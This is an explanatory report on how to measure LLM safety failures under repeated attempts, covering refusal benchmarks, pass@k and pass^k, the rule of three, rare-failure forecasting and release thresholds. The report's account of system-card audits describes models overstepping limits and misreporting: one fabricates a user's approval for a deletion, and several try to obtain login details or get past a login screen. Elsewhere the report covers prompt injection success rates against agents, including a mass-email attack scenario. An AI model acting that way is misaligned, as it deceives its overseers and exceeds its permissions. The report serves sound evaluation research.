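*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows a method from engineering, where manufacturers run a component repeatedly under stress to find out how often it fails. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model attempted every prompt three times at temperature 0, roughly as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. All four models had fewer failure-free prompts after 100 attempts than after three.

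GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had similar safety scores in the three-attempt test, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. Over 100 attempts, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that Gemma can be expected to fail 2.5 times as often in use, a difference the three-attempt scores did not show.

The number of attempts cannot fully explain this result. A mean over three attempts is noisier than a mean over 100, but it isn't biased towards safety. The benchmark score gives half marks to a response that fails to refuse clearly, and none to a harmful or incoherent one. Scoring the 100 attempts this way would give about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma. Chance is very unlikely to have raised both scores so far in the three-attempt test, so something else must have differed between the tests, probably the scoring.

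The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were incoherent text, and 1.3% of its responses were harmful. Of Gemma's responses, 5.4% were harmful and another 14.1% did not clearly refuse. If only harmful responses count, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B.

A companion paper on the same four models, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gives the number of prompts as about 225. The mean failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures in three attempts. If every pair had failed at the mean rate, only 63% would have had no failures. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, some of which failed all three times.

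With more attempts, many prompts that had seemed safe turned out to fail occasionally. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 attempts. Broadwater also reports that several models changed rank, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because the paper contains no table of ranks and GPT-OSS-20B stays ahead of Gemma on both measures.

### Why the overall refusal rate barely moves

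An older study, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict these results. The researchers tested more than 50 models on 440 unsafe requests covering 44 topics. When they ran the test three times on 26 open-weight models, the overall share of requests each model carried out hardly changed between runs. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 for six models changed the share by −3 to +5 percentage points. They concluded that random sampling has no significant effect on refusals.

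This conclusion holds for a model's overall refusal rate, but the model may still treat individual requests inconsistently. Suppose a model always refuses 330 of the 440 requests and refuses each of the other 110 half the time. Two runs will give different results for about 55 requests, but roughly equal numbers will change in each direction, so the overall rate will have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points.

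A test with hundreds of requests should therefore produce a steady overall rate, whether or not the model is consistent on any one of them. This makes the mean a good statistic for comparing models. In SORRY-Bench, some models carried out fewer than 10% of the requests and others more than 90%, so a percentage point or two of random variation made little difference to the comparison. But a developer who wants to know whether a model will refuse a particular request every time has to repeat that request.

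Repeating a request word for word covers only part of the variation in real use, because a model that refuses one wording a hundred times in a row can accept another on the first try. Xie and colleagues also rewrote their requests in 20 ways, and a single change of writing style increased the share of requests carried out by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models they tested.

### Two readings of a 90.3% refusal rate

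Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test in which users ask a coding agent for help with clearly malicious work, such as creating malware. Anthropic ran 61 such prompts ten times each, without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, so it failed to refuse in 59 of 610 attempts. Those failures could come from as few as six prompts or as many as 59.

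| | About six prompts always fail | Every prompt fails a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Refused all ten times (pass^10) | 90% | 36% |
| At least one failure in ten attempts | 10% | 64% |

If six prompts always fail and the others never do, the developer can look at what the six have in common and train the model to refuse them. Someone with a different malicious request would gain nothing by repeating it. If every prompt fails a tenth of the time, the developer has no obvious weakness to fix, and anyone who asks ten times will probably get help with almost any request on the list.

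The truth is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic could find out from the data it already has, by counting the prompts that the model refused in all ten attempts. It can't do this for its test of harmful computer-use tasks, because it seems to have made only one attempt at each task. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them, which is exactly 96 of 112.

Some of the card's other tests come closer to measuring dependable behaviour because they use whole conversations. A simulated user gradually steers the model towards a harmful outcome, and the model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests but passed 60% of the conversations (margin of error 14 points). With Anthropic's claude.ai instructions, it passed 94%.

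The score probably fell from 99.3% to 60% because later turns are harder, as the user applies pressure and can build on what the model has already said. The two tests also have different grading criteria. Rare, random lapses adding up are a poor explanation, because if the model had an independent 99.3% chance of behaving well at each turn, a conversation would need about 73 turns for the chance of getting through it to fall to 60%. Repeating the single requests would not have revealed the weakness in later turns.

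### Attack success in one attempt and in many

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. Testers often report the attack success rate at k, which is how often at least one of k attempts succeeds.

The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models on 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks that had already worked against a range of models. The tests did not include Anthropic's special defences against prompt injection. The figures in brackets are what we would expect if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

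| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% (0.7%) | 1.0% (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% (3.9%) | 4.8% (5.8%) |

The expected figures for Fable 5.1 use a success rate of 0.07% (five of 7,124 attempts), which the table rounds to 0.1%. A reader who started from 0.1% would expect 1.0% after ten attempts and 1.5% after 15, and might wrongly conclude that repeated attempts were less effective than independent ones.

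Opus 5's result at 15 attempts is lower than it would be if attempts were independent. Even a single-attempt rate of 0.35%, the lowest that rounds to 0.4%, would then give 5.1%. Opus 5's failures were therefore somewhat concentrated in certain scenarios or attacks. Fable 5.1's result matches independence, but this doesn't show that all scenarios were equally safe, because when every rate is very low, 15 attempts multiply the chance of success by almost 15 however the risk is spread across scenarios.

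Most of the successful attacks were on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. The success rate against these agents after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other uses of tools. For a company that plans to let Fable 5.1 operate its employees' computers, the 4.1% is more relevant than the overall 1.0%.

### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

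The attacks in that benchmark were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also reports two other kinds of test. One uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice, and the other is a browser test with attacks first developed against an older model. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 without prompt injection probes, an extra defence that checks what an agent reads for hidden instructions.

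| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 of 110 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

In the coding test, only 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker still broke 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had had that success rate, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken them all, so the nine it didn't break must have been much harder than the rest. Successful browser attacks were even more concentrated, with all 29 in just ten scenarios.

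The two statistics can also rank models differently. In the computer-use test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice, in two different scenarios, while attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better by number of attempts, but Opus 5 did better by number of scenarios. (Anthropic rightly regards a difference between two and five successes in 2,800 attempts as noise.) In the coding test, attacks succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1, but the numbers of scenarios the attacker broke were much closer, at 27 and 31.

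The attacker's skill mattered more than the number of attempts. In coding scenarios, the fixed attacks had only a 0.3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts, and a stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 56.87%. The comparison is rough because the fixed benchmark used different scenarios, but no plausible number of repeats with the fixed attacks would have led a tester to expect a 56.87% success rate.

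These results describe Fable 5.1 as a product rather than the model alone. When a safety classifier detects a risky request, it can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, including all those in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, with no successful attacks. The 9.26% is therefore the right figure for a customer of the product, but it is very little evidence of how the newer model itself behaves.

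### What an average audit score can show

Anthropic's broadest evidence about the conduct of Mythos 5.1 comes from an automated audit. In each of about 4,100 investigations, one model simulates a situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another scores the result on several dozen measures, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. The situations come from about 2,100 descriptions, most written by hand. The card reports the mean score over all the investigations, out of 10.

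By this statistic, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A mean suits such comparisons because all the models face the same situations. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models and often hard to interpret on their own. One reason is that the judge scores almost every conversation on every measure, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for harmful sexual content. A low average on a measure may therefore partly reflect how few situations gave the model a chance to misbehave in that way.

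An average score is a poor measure of rare but serious misconduct. If the scale starts at 1, one investigation with the worst possible score raises the mean by only about 0.002. Forty-one such investigations, or 1% of the total, would raise it by 0.09. An additional point on each of 369 investigations, giving them a score of 2 for what might be trivial lapses, would raise it by the same amount. A count of the investigations above some high score would distinguish the two cases.

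The audit is more thorough than 4,100 single attempts would be, because the investigating model can go back and try again, and one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. The audit also measures how consistently a model behaves when the same situation is repeated. But even with both features, averaging severe and trivial results together can hide the severe ones.

Other parts of the card describe conduct too rare to have much effect on an average. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. If behaviour like this occurred once in 10,000 attempts, there would be a 34% chance of seeing at least one example in 4,100 attempts. Anthropic accepts that some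 behaviour is too rare to measure well with any feasible number of investigations, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

An average can also hide behaviour that is very common in a narrow set of situations. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then built a separate test that showed models a login screen without giving them a password. Every Claude model it tested tried to get login details every time, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious steps to get past the login screen in around 20% of attempts. A single attempt at this test is enough to reveal that a model tries to get login details, which a thousand attempts at other tasks would miss.

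If calling a model "broadly aligned" means that it behaves well in most of a wide range of situations, a good average over thousands of varied investigations is reasonable evidence for the claim. But many readers will take it to mean that the model can be relied on not to do anything seriously wrong, which a good average cannot show. To support this stronger claim, a developer would need to report the worst results as well as the average, and explain why the situations it tested are the ones that matter.

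### Does every model fail if the attacker keeps trying?

Anthropic calls the assumptions in its tests with automated attackers "deliberately permissive", because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and then gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and each further attempt increases their risk of being caught. A critic could go further and object that worst-case figures are useless, since any attack with some chance of success will almost certainly succeed eventually, and so every model would do badly.

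Worst-case figures can stop being informative. Against the stronger coding attacker, prompt injection probes reduced the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but the attacker broke all 40 scenarios with or without them. For Fable 5.1, the probes reduced the success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, while the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would be a serious obstacle to an attacker who could expect to be caught after two or three failures, but the scenario counts alone make them look almost worthless.

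Worst-case figures can still distinguish between models and between safeguards when some scenarios resist attack almost completely. With 200 attempts, the first coding attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 but only seven for Sonnet 5. In the browser test, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

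A large number of attempts is also sometimes realistic. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 0.07% chance of obeying, the attacker has up to a 50% chance of at least one success, and no recipient sees more than one attempt. The chance could be much lower, since a given email may work on nearly all the agents or on none. An individual user may reasonably care most about the 0.07% chance that their own agent obeys, but a company that runs all the agents has to consider the chance that at least one of them does.

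The sensible response to the objection is to choose a number of attempts that fits the attacker, which testers can often do without running anything new. For example, they could use Gray Swan's 200 attempts at each coding scenario to estimate how often an attacker with only five attempts would succeed. The published totals imply that such an attacker would succeed against Fable 5.1 without probes in between 12% and 37% of scenarios on average. Knowing the number of successes in each scenario would narrow that range to a single estimate.

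## How many attempts a claim about rare failures needs

Gray Swan's attacks on coding agents succeeded often enough for testers to estimate a success rate. But many safety tests end without a failure, and the developer then has to work out how low a failure rate it can claim from that result.

### What a clean record proves

If a model fails each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it will pass n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

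(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When n independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, n attempts without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
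|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer therefore needs about three failure-free test attempts per deployment use to support a claim that it expects less than one failure in deployment. To support a claim that the chance of any failure is below 10%, it needs about 28 per use. A single failure in the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

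Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm as well as how many patients they followed. In an AI evaluation, finding failures depends on the grader. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

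A claim that a new model fails half as often as an old one needs more evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a run of prompts without a failure should change the odds between two failure rates. If 0.1% and 0.05% seemed equally likely beforehand, 520 prompts without a failure (the size of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark) still leave a 44% chance that the rate is 0.1%. It takes 4,602 such prompts to make the higher rate one-tenth as likely as the lower one, or 458 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

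### Ten attempts at each of 61 prompts

Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests used 61 prompts with ten attempts at each. Suppose a model had refused all 610 times. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.49%, which is valid for the model's mean failure rate on those 61 prompts, but the developer wants to know the rate for malicious requests in general. If the model either always or never refuses a given prompt, the repeat attempts add nothing, so the test amounts to 61 observations and the bound is 4.8%, about ten times higher.

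Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. With m attempts at each prompt, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. The last column of the next table applies this to Mythos 5.1's refusal rate of 90.3% on the 61 prompts.

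| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 610 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 321 | 3.2 points |
| 0.258 | 3.3 | 184 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 10 | 61 | 7.4 points |

The value of 0.258 was measured outside safety testing, in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Anthropic could calculate ρ for its own test because some attempts failed. A tester who sees no failures can't calculate it, because there is no variation to measure, and has to use a value from a similar test.

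Reports often leave out the information readers need for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one. A simple precaution is to average the attempts at each prompt and treat each prompt as one observation, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does.

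Kaur applies the same reasoning to human red-teamers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one independent trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert, or at least with no memory of the first attempt.

A tester who can make 610 attempts learns most about malicious requests in general by trying 610 different prompts once each, but won't learn whether the model treats any one of them consistently.

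### Rare failures at deployment scale

A failure rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million uses, but a test of 1,000 attempts would show no failures 90% of the time.

Many prompts that look safe can still cause failures this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

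Larsen recommends at least three attempts per prompt to find a model's most common response, which is much easier than showing that failures are rare. If none of the three attempts fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt is still 63%.

### Why extremes are harder to estimate than means

Succeeding on every attempt is hard, so a small test may contain no task that a model always solves. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model can force a win against a chess engine. Twelve models tried each position three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games but won all three attempts at just seven positions, for a pass^3 of 5.9%.

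Chai and colleagues recalculated the scores on random subsets of the positions. With ten positions, Gemini's pass^3 was zero in 50.6% of subsets, and GPT-5.5's was zero in 75.5%. This is roughly what the counts imply, because ten positions include on average only 0.6 of the seven that Gemini passed on all three attempts. The mean was also unreliable at this size, usually falling between 3.3% and 43.3%, but with 100 positions the range narrowed to between 19.7% and 24.3%. Even on the full set, the standard error is about 2.2 points for Gemini's pass^3, more than a third of its value, and 2.9 points for the mean, about an eighth of its value.

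Pass^k also magnifies errors in the estimated success rate. If a model succeeds 98% of the time on every task, its pass^10 is 82%. If the 98% estimate could be off by one percentage point either way, pass^10 could be anywhere from 74% to 90%.

A maximum keeps rising with the number of attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A developer who reports the best of 100 will therefore appear to have a better model than a rival who reports the best of ten, even if the models are identical. The remedy is to estimate both scores for the same number of attempts, k, which can be no larger than the smaller number actually run. Gemini's pass@k on XiangqiBench was 22.1% for one attempt, 33.1% for two and 38.7% for three, and Chai and colleagues warn against extrapolating from three attempts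 to larger k.

### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose this as a replacement for pass@k in comparing models. For one prompt with ten clean attempts, the update works as follows:

1. Treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one failure and one success.
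2. Add the ten successes, which makes one failure and 11 successes.
3. The posterior mean, the average of the updated probabilities, is 1/12, or 8.3%.
4. The rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or 24%. The range from 0 to 24% is a 95% credible interval.

The credible interval gives the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range, which the 26% bound from the same ten attempts does not. However, the interval depends on the prior. The method also works for graded results, such as partly correct answers, by starting with one imaginary result in each grade.

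The uniform prior is a poor choice for rare failures. Hariri and colleagues update each task separately and then average, which in effect adds one imaginary failure per task. If a model has no failures in 610 attempts, ten at each of 61 prompts, their formula estimates a failure rate of 8.3%, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. This doesn't affect model rankings, the method's main purpose, because with a uniform prior and equal numbers of attempts it always ranks models in the same order as the plain mean. For a safety claim, a tester would need a better prior, and Hariri and colleagues allow one built from earlier results, such as those of a previous version of the model. If that version had passed 90 attempts at each prompt, the estimate would fall to 1/102, or 1.0%, but a tester should use this prior only with good reason to think the two versions behave alike.

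In tests with 11 models on mathematics competitions, the Bayesian ranking needed fewer attempts to settle than rankings by pass@k. On one competition it took an average of 44 attempts per question, compared with about 70 for pass@k. However, the target was the ranking by mean score after 80 attempts, which favored the Bayesian method because it is equivalent to ranking by the mean.

Whatever the prior, the calculation assumes that each task has a fixed success rate and that attempts are independent. It also treats the tasks in the test as the only ones of interest, so the interval does not include uncertainty about other tasks.

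### Modelling how tasks differ

The hierarchical framework that Milletarì and Kundu published in November 2026 adds this missing uncertainty. It treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population and the attempts as a random sample within each task. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the mean is:

τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here τ² is the variance of the per-task rates and q is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. (This is the design effect in another form, since ρ equals τ² divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate.)

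Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the formula with a simulation of 20 tasks whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 20 attempts at each. The mean was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the hierarchical standard error is 7.3. Unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would reduce it only to about 7.1, while spreading the 400 attempts over 80 tasks would reduce it to about 4.

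The framework is less useful when every attempt succeeds. Both terms of the estimated variance are then zero, and so is the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish a true rate of zero or one. A tester in this position should go back to the rule of three, applying it to the number of prompts if the claim is about new prompts.

The framework's main assumption is that the tasks are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Benchmark authors usually choose tasks deliberately, often in groups of similar tasks, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the formula estimates.

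### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

With n test prompts, neither of these methods predicts failures much rarer than one in n. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rarer failures by using more information from each prompt. A single response is either harmful or not, but every prompt has some probability of producing a harmful one. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 is closer to failure than one with a probability of one in a billion.

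Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

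The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest values follow this pattern whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harmful probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In a straight-line forecast, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the harmful probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A tester could foresee a serious weakness this way before seeing any harmful responses.

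Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

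Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from a thousand test prompts to a billion uses would cover six, and nobody has checked the method over that range.

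### Later work on forecasting

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model's response is harmful in any form, rather than using a fixed sentence. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sampled responses from it, and weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. A response that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write counts as a hundredth of a response. With 500 samples, this method, called importance sampling, could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

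The estimates varied widely with wording. Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one of 25 ordinary rewordings. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen prompts with good accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so for nearly every unseen prompt they had already measured another wording of the same request.

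The method of Jones and colleagues was less accurate on a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, and by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to show a large error.

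Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail. The line may not stay straight beyond the test data, and the test set may not include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the other prompts could not have predicted how the model would respond to those attacks.

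Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make the forecast accurate. In the experiment where the model had to keep a password secret, training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. A gentler form of training reduced the error about threefold on the toxic prompts. The method needs safeguards because training can also make failures more predictable by making them more common. When they removed the safeguards, the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have not tried the method on models above 8 billion parameters.

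### Test prompts and real prompts

All these calculations, including the rule of three, assume that the attempts and prompts in the test resemble those in deployment. Without this assumption, as Kaur points out, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures could all come from a kind of prompt that the test never included.

Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This mismatch weakens claims about ordinary use, but not necessarily claims about attacks, which the benchmarks are meant to resemble.

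Jones and colleagues suggest that developers test ordinary use with prompts from past conversations or a small trial release. Attacks are harder to sample because attackers adapt to each model. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging existing benchmarks.

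## Naming the statistic in reports and release thresholds

A developer cannot settle a release decision, even with well-estimated results, if the threshold gives only a percentage, because "50% success" and "95% safe" can each mean several different things.

### One set of results, two verdicts

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches "50% success" on five exploit tasks, and promises to release only models that are "95% safe" on five harmful requests. Testers make ten attempts at each task and each request, with these invented results:

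| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits completed in ten attempts | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 18 of 50 |
| Safe responses in ten attempts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 48 of 50 |

The model's mean success rate on the exploits is 36%, which is below the threshold, but its pass@10 is 80%, well above it, because the model completed four of the five exploits at least once. On the harmful requests, its mean of 96% satisfies the release rule, but its pass^10 of 60% does not, because it responded safely all ten times to only three of the five requests. Someone could therefore argue for release by quoting the two means, or against it by quoting pass@10 and pass^10, without misreporting any result.

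Naming pass@k or pass^k without k would still leave both decisions open:

| k | pass@k on the exploits | pass^k on the harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 96% |
| 2 | 47% | 92% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% |
| 5 | 65% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |

The exploit score passes 50% at the third attempt, and the safety score falls below 95% at the second.

A developer should choose the percentage and the statistic together, because the same percentage can be strict with one statistic and lenient with another. If every task has the same success rate, a model needs to succeed on only 6.7% of attempts to reach a pass@10 of 50%, but it has to respond safely on 99.5% of attempts to reach a pass^10 of 95%. In Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability, the company's recalculation of the score would have reversed the result for any threshold between 0.15 and 0.72.

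### What published guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover only reporting quality, so a developer can satisfy them all with a poor test. For full credit, a developer must report the most appropriate summary statistics, briefly justify the choice, and give a measure of uncertainty and the number of suite runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. They add that the maximum may deserve more weight for dangerous capabilities, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm.

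The performance criteria do not require pass@k, pass^k or the number of successes on each task, though they encourage a plot of the full distribution. They also do not define "maximum". In one of the standard's invented examples, a model has a mean of 47.3% and a maximum of 68.8%, the score of its best suite run. Another example reports 63.7% for the best of five attempts, but the model also had a larger computing budget, so readers cannot tell how much the extra attempts contributed.

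STREAM also asks developers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In its example, a developer registered in advance that "a score below 60%" would be strong evidence against the capability. The example does not name a statistic. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their examples to illustrate separate criteria, but if we apply this threshold to the invented results above, the mean of 47.3% would count as strong evidence against the capability and the two higher scores would not.

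*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), more recent guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to make several attempts at each task and to document how they combine the results, because the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and the mean "affects what is being measured". The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union.

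The network recommends the mean for typical performance and "worst-case statistics for risk assessment". Evaluators could easily misapply the second recommendation by reporting a model's lowest score in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the worst case for the public is the model's best performance. The guidance also excludes refusal tests and propensity evaluations, so it offers little help with claims about safe behaviour.

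The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists generating several responses and choosing the best as one way to bring out a model's abilities. It notes that malicious actors differ in computing resources and in how well they can assess a model's outputs. A tester needs to know both to decide whether pass@k is appropriate and what k should be. But the institute's post describing the protocol doesn't name a statistic or suggest a number of attempts.

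Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" If testers repeat the input ten times, the answer may be "nine times out of ten", and they need a rule for turning that into a pass or a fail. Anthropic also explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Suppose the successor to our invented model responds safely ten times to four of the requests and seven times to the fifth. Its mean falls from 96% to 94%, but its pass^10 rises from 60% to 80%, so whether it counts as safer than its predecessor depends on which statistic is used.

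The number of attempts is also in dispute in the United States. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the federal standards agency, NIST, invited comments on draft guidance until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the draft for treating the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers make five attempts at each task and want NIST to treat repetition as a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to report how much results vary on each task, which shows whether failures always occur on the same tasks.

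Their own tests suggest this matters in practice. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model tested. The comment to NIST adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to work alone. With a single threshold of 90%, the agent would pass for both uses.

### How public trackers label their scores

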